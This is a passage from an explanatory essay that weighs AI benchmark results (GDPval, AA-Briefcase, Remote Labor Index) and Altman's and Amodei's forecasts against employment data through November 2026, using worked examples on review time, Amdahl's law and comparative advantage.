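| Illustration: 74% good enough, 20-minute review | 4.5 | 20 | 105 | 130 | 3.12 times |

The professional would have lost time by trying GPT-4o. With a model that succeeds 74% of the time, the work takes a little over half as long as before. Even a model that never failed would make the professional less than four times faster, because someone would still have to spend 109 minutes checking its work. For the model with the 74% success rate, cutting the review to 20 minutes would save almost as much time as eliminating its failures.

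The limit depends on the averages used. Elsewhere in the paper, the average open task takes 9.5 hours, which would raise the limit from about 3.6 times to 5 times. The review time is also probably too high for many offices. It comes from graders who were seeing the task for the first time, and a manager who knows the client would be quicker. Firms often check human work too, but the formula doesn't include that time.

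Other omissions make the model look better than it is. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, and the GDPval paper acknowledges that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's requests already exist, but a professional delegating a task has to write one. If that takes an hour, the speed-up in the 74% case falls from 1.85 to 1.45. A firm could get close to the 100-fold figure by skipping the review, but with GPT-5, up to 18% of the work it sent out would have been unusable.

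### From a task to a job

GDPval leaves out a large part of most jobs. It excludes physical work, communication between people, tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, and tasks that need personal data or a company's own software. Models get one attempt and can't ask questions or revise a draft after comments. Patwardhan and colleagues don't conclude that a model which matches an accountant on most accounting tasks can do an accountant's job.

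The requests are also unusually complete. Graders rated 89% of them as well specified, and Epoch AI, a research group, describes GDPval as a test of "well-specified tasks". In one experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Missing context can be harder to find in an office, where a colleague might know the figure but not have written it down.

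In the golf club task, someone has already written down the steps for making a reservation and taken the screenshots. The model gets the steps in a Word file and has to present them well, whereas a new concierge would have to learn them by watching colleagues and asking questions. The test begins after much of the difficult work is done. OpenAI makes a similar point about lawyers, who may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help.

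The gap is wider still for managers. Five of the 44 occupations are first-line supervisors, who oversee police officers, factory workers, office staff and two kinds of sales staff. GDPval can test the reports that supervisors write. But most of a police sergeant's value lies in knowing which officers to send where and what to do when one of them makes a mistake, which a sergeant can't submit as a document.

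GDPval supports a narrower claim about delegating work. Experts rated its tasks highly for how well they represented real work, and professionals spend many hours producing documents like these. If models can match that work from a good brief, someone who knows the firm can write the brief and hand over the rest. OpenAI takes roughly this view in its announcement, and acknowledges that most jobs involve more than tasks that can be written down.

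OpenAI said it would extend GDPval to more occupations, interactive tasks and vaguer requests. Artificial Analysis has built a separate test, AA-Briefcase, that partly meets these aims. Its 91 tasks belong to four business projects lasting several weeks, and a model has to find the relevant information in thousands of files, including chat logs, emails and interview transcripts. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, even though it had scored lower on GDPval-AA, so producing a good document from a brief and finding the relevant information in a messy project seem to be partly different skills. AA-Briefcase still gives models no colleagues to consult, and they start each task without their own earlier work.

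### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on larger pieces of work, using real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

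In autumn 2025, the best models matched professionals in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons but on only one freelance project in 40. Both tests use a professional's work as the standard, so the difference probably comes from the kind of work they test. A project has more parts than a single task, and a client may reject all of it because of one bad part.

Failures compound across the parts of a project as they do across the steps of a task, and that alone can produce a gap of this size. If a project has five parts, each as hard as a GDPval task, a model that succeeds on 47.6% of parts completes 2.4% of projects. At 74% it completes 22%, and at 84% it completes about 42%. This is only an illustration, because the number five was chosen to fit the first result and real failures tend to occur together. But it explains how the same improvement in models can produce a steady rise on single tasks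 and a much steeper rise from near zero on whole projects.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is better evidence for Altman and Amodei's argument than another few points on GDPval would be, because the agents had to deliver something a client had wanted to buy. But freelance projects are still a favourable sample of work, because clients hire freelancers for jobs that an outsider can do from a brief and tend to give their own staff the work that depends on knowing the firm.

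## From capable agents to automated jobs: the forecasts and the record

An agent that can do most of an accountant's tasks will put accountants out of work only if firms buy it and reorganise their work around it. The tasks left to people must also be too few, or too little in demand, to keep the same number of accountants busy. For the job losses to last, the economy must fail to create other work for the people displaced. Altman now doubts that this will happen quickly, while Amodei still expects much of it within a few years.

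### Altman's forecast and its outcome

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) quotes the passage in full. OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said ChatGPT would soon do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

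A year later, Newport argued in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the forecast had failed. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were already good at multi-step programming tasks, and the industry expected agents to become as capable at other work. But no equivalent product appeared for other occupations in 2025. In one of Newport's examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

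Altman had written only that the "first" agents "may" arrive, and coding agents arguably met that standard. His claim about the output of companies was much less accurate, at least outside software. Newport's other conclusion, that nobody knows how to build digital employees, has held up less well. By November 2026 the best agent could match a professional on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

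Altman's views on employment changed more than his views on the technology. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), he told a conference in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He called OpenAI's technical predictions roughly right and its social and economic ones "pretty wrong". He said the risk of a jobs apocalypse remained, but he no longer expected one, partly because of his own experience. He had let an AI answer his messages under the name "Sam's AI", then went back to answering some himself because he found that people care about dealing with a person.

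In August Altman gave the podcaster David Senra a different explanation. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, because people keep buying from the same companies, and "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". In the interview, described in The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he also blamed AI companies for not yet designing the right product. He admitted that he still scrolled through his inbox by hand, although he had a better way to do it, because part of his mind saw this as what work is.

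Altman has used his own inbox as evidence for both explanations, but they support different forecasts. If customers and colleagues want to deal with a person, some work will stay with people however good the models become, whereas if the obstacle is habit, the work will stay with them only until habits change.

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, mostly supports the first explanation. It argues that AI may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, because customers may want human contact, institutions may need someone to hold accountable, and lower prices may increase demand.

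Altman has meanwhile become more confident about what models can do, though he is still talking about tasks. In November 2026 he said that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts" of white-collar jobs, and that it mostly could not at the start of the year, according to The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026).

### How long adoption can take

Amodei had thought about delays before Altman's change of mind. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, meaning how much a little more of one input adds when the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can similarly limit what extra intelligence achieves:

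- the speed of the outside world, including experiments, existing software and communication with people
- missing data
- systems too chaotic for anyone to predict
- human constraints such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

He expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen as AI finds ways around some of them. For instance, a trial that needs live animals today might one day need only cells in a dish.

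These limits slow projects, but they protect jobs only in some cases. If a client takes a week to answer a question, the tax return takes a week longer whether an accountant or an agent is waiting. The delay keeps an accountant employed only if someone has to phone the client and the client won't talk to a machine.

In his early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei described one fast exponential for models' abilities and a second, slightly later one for their spread, or diffusion, through firms and working habits. Patel suspected that people blame slow diffusion when the models fall short. He argued that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a human one, because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer can hire copies of a model that has already worked well. Amodei replied that large companies still need legal and security approval, and that they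 adopt even an easy tool like Claude Code months later than start-ups do.

Both points seem right. Approval procedures explain a delay of months at a bank, but not why Patel, who runs a small business, kept hiring editors.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that slow diffusion will "merely buy us time". He argues that if established firms don't adopt AI, start-ups will either help them do so or take their customers. This conflicts with Altman's remark that people keep buying from the same company. Altman's example to Senra was the video-rental chain Blockbuster, which people kept visiting after Netflix started mailing DVDs. But Blockbuster eventually went bankrupt, so the example fits Amodei's view at least as well.

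### The work left for people

At an event in New York in May 2026, Amodei used Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox to explain why automating most of a job need not eliminate it. Amdahl's law is the rule about bottlenecks that he had also mentioned to Patel. The Jevons paradox is named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes him repeating that the last 10% of a job "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do".

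Suppose 100 accountants each work 40 hours a week and a tax return takes 10 hours, so together they finish 400 returns a week. AI then takes over 9 of the 10 hours at almost no cost, but a person still has to spend the last hour talking to the client and signing the return. By Amdahl's law, each accountant can now finish at most ten times as many returns as before, however fast the AI is. How many accountants keep their jobs depends on how many returns people buy at the lower price.

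| Returns sold per week | Accountants needed at 10 hours each | At 1 hour each | At 6 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |

If sales double, 80 of the 100 accountants lose their jobs. All 100 keep their jobs only if sales rise tenfold. If the price falls in line with the labour, from $1,000 to $100, a tenfold rise means customers spend as much on tax returns in total as they did before. Employment grows only if they spend more, as in the Jevons case.

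Lower prices would do little to increase demand for tax returns, since few people need more than one a year. They may increase demand for software much more, because many small firms want programs they can't afford. Amodei's remark that the 10% expands to fill everyone's time is therefore true only of products that people would buy in much larger quantities. It did not hold for farming, his own example, where the share of Americans living on farms fell from about 90% to a few percent over 250 years, partly because people can eat only so much.

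The last column of the table shows what happens as AI improves further. With six minutes of human work left in each return, the accountants need 100 times the original sales to keep their jobs. When no human work is left, no increase in sales can preserve those jobs.

Economists have another argument for that situation, called comparative advantage. Suppose a model can prepare 100 returns or handle 20 client calls in an hour, and an accountant can do one of either. In the time the model takes to handle one call, it could prepare five returns, while the accountant could prepare only one. Total output is therefore highest if the accountant takes calls, so the accountant still has useful work to do.

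If the model costs $2 an hour, it handles a call for 10 cents, and a client who doesn't mind talking to a machine has no reason to pay the accountant more than 10 cents for an hour's work. Arranging the call could cost more than that. Amodei says more generally that human wages might be very low, and that tiny transaction costs might make it pointless to employ people at all.

The result changes if computing is scarce. At $2,000 an hour for the model, the same call costs $100 and the accountant can earn a living. Amodei accepted in 2024 that comparative advantage would keep people employed while AI remained expensive at some tasks, perhaps a little past the arrival of his "country of geniuses". In November 2026 Altman called electricity supply the industry's biggest bottleneck. If he is right, scarce electricity could protect some wages for a time, although the falling prices he predicts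 in *Three Observations* would weaken that protection.

### Amodei's forecast of displaced workers

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the figure for entry-level jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he grants that earlier technologies moved workers from farms to factories and later to offices, and that wages rose. He would "bet pretty strongly" against the same outcome this time, for four reasons.

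The first is that models are improving, especially at coding, faster than people can retrain. Amodei concedes that this speed alone makes the transition more painful but doesn't prevent a recovery.

The breadth of AI's abilities matters more in the long run. A graduate who can't find a job in finance can usually try consulting or law, which require similar general abilities, but AI may affect all of these fields at once. It may also be good at whatever new occupations appear. If so, firms could give that work to AI too, and it would no longer be reassuring that the economy has always produced new kinds of work, which is the usual answer to fears about automation.

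Amodei also sees AI advancing from the level of a mediocre coder to that of a strong one, then a very strong one, with other office work following. People can retrain if AI takes over their profession, but they can't easily become more intelligent, so he fears that those with lower cognitive ability could form an unemployed or badly paid "underclass".

His last reason is that AI companies look for the gaps in their models and fill them, and such gaps are where people usually find work after a new machine arrives. For example, image models once drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and developers soon fixed this. Developers fill a gap by collecting tasks that show the weakness and training the model on them. It is much less clear that this would work for the unwritten preferences that Patel's editors learn over months.

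Amodei is less certain about work that benefits from a human touch, which Altman considers irreplaceable. He doubts there is enough of it to employ nearly everyone, and mentions that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, found Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her.

Amodei's May 2026 remarks, which Lichtenberg presents as a change of narrative, were mainly a change of emphasis. Amodei had made the same argument about the remaining 10% in 2024 and again in January 2026, each time describing it as a stage that would end. At the May event, he also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption". His warnings went further in June. Another Lichtenberg article, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026), reports that he described lasting job loss as possibly "an intrinsic property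 of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

The forecast is hard to test because it spans four years. In May 2026, the earliest date, unemployment was far below the predicted level, but the prediction could still come true by May 2030.

### Employment data up to November 2026

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory compared unemployment across workers and found that those whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not done relatively worse than less exposed workers. Overall unemployment was 4.2% in June, and McCrory did not expect AI to raise it noticeably over the following year. He also found no occupation in which Claude handles every task.

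Comparing the two groups is a sensible way to remove influences that affect everyone, such as a recession. But US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job are not counted in any occupation, and the comparison could miss the entry-level workers Amodei is worried about. Lichtenberg thinks McCrory's data undercut Amodei's description of AI as a "general labor substitute". The data undercut it only for the present, and Amodei had written in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

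In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is compatible with McCrory's result, because people who don't get an office job may find other work, keep studying or stop looking, and none of them would count as unemployed office workers.

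Comparing people of the same age rules out causes that affect all young workers equally, but it cannot by itself rule out causes specific to the occupations exposed to AI. Technology firms, for example, employ many young programmers, and they hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. To separate AI's effect from such causes, researchers would need to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

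The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate in a November 2026 report, covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from reduced hiring, and the report lists AI as a possible cause.

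Of the three designs, this one provides the weakest evidence about cause. It compares actual employment with the trend from earlier years, so the gap includes the effects of everything that has changed since then. The decline also began within weeks of GPT-4's release, long before agents could do much office work, so AI can hardly explain its start, though it could have deepened the decline later. The shortfall is about 1% of the 148 million jobs in OpenAI's framework, which is small compared with Amodei's forecast.

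The drop in hiring still matters, because a firm that adopts AI gradually may find it easier to leave vacancies unfilled than to dismiss people, which would hurt beginners first. The early stages of Amodei's forecast would look like this, but so would an ordinary slowdown in hiring.

### Commercial interest

A critic can reasonably suspect that forecasts of automation are partly advertising, because both men gain if investors believe AI will do most office work. The wages paid for that work would then be the market their companies could capture. OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock-market listing in the same month that Altman ruled out a jobs apocalypse, and Reuters had reported that the company might seek a $1 trillion valuation.

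The usual reply, that predicting mass unemployment is a strange way to advertise, is only partly convincing. Such predictions frighten the public and invite regulation, and Amodei's essay even discusses a tax aimed at AI companies. Altman also publicly admitted that he had been wrong. But a frightening forecast can still impress investors, and a reassuring one is useful to a company facing a public backlash. Lichtenberg raises this second possibility about Amodei's milder tone in May, when Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

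Self-interest could explain either an alarming forecast or a reassuring one, so it cannot show which is wrong. It is a better reason to discount claims that outsiders can't check, such as Amodei's account of how much AI speeds up work inside Anthropic. Readers can judge his argument about breadth and Altman's point about inertia without trusting either man. McCrory's conclusion counts against his chief executive's forecast but suits a company that wants to avoid blame for unemployment, so researchers who don't work for an AI company need to check it too.
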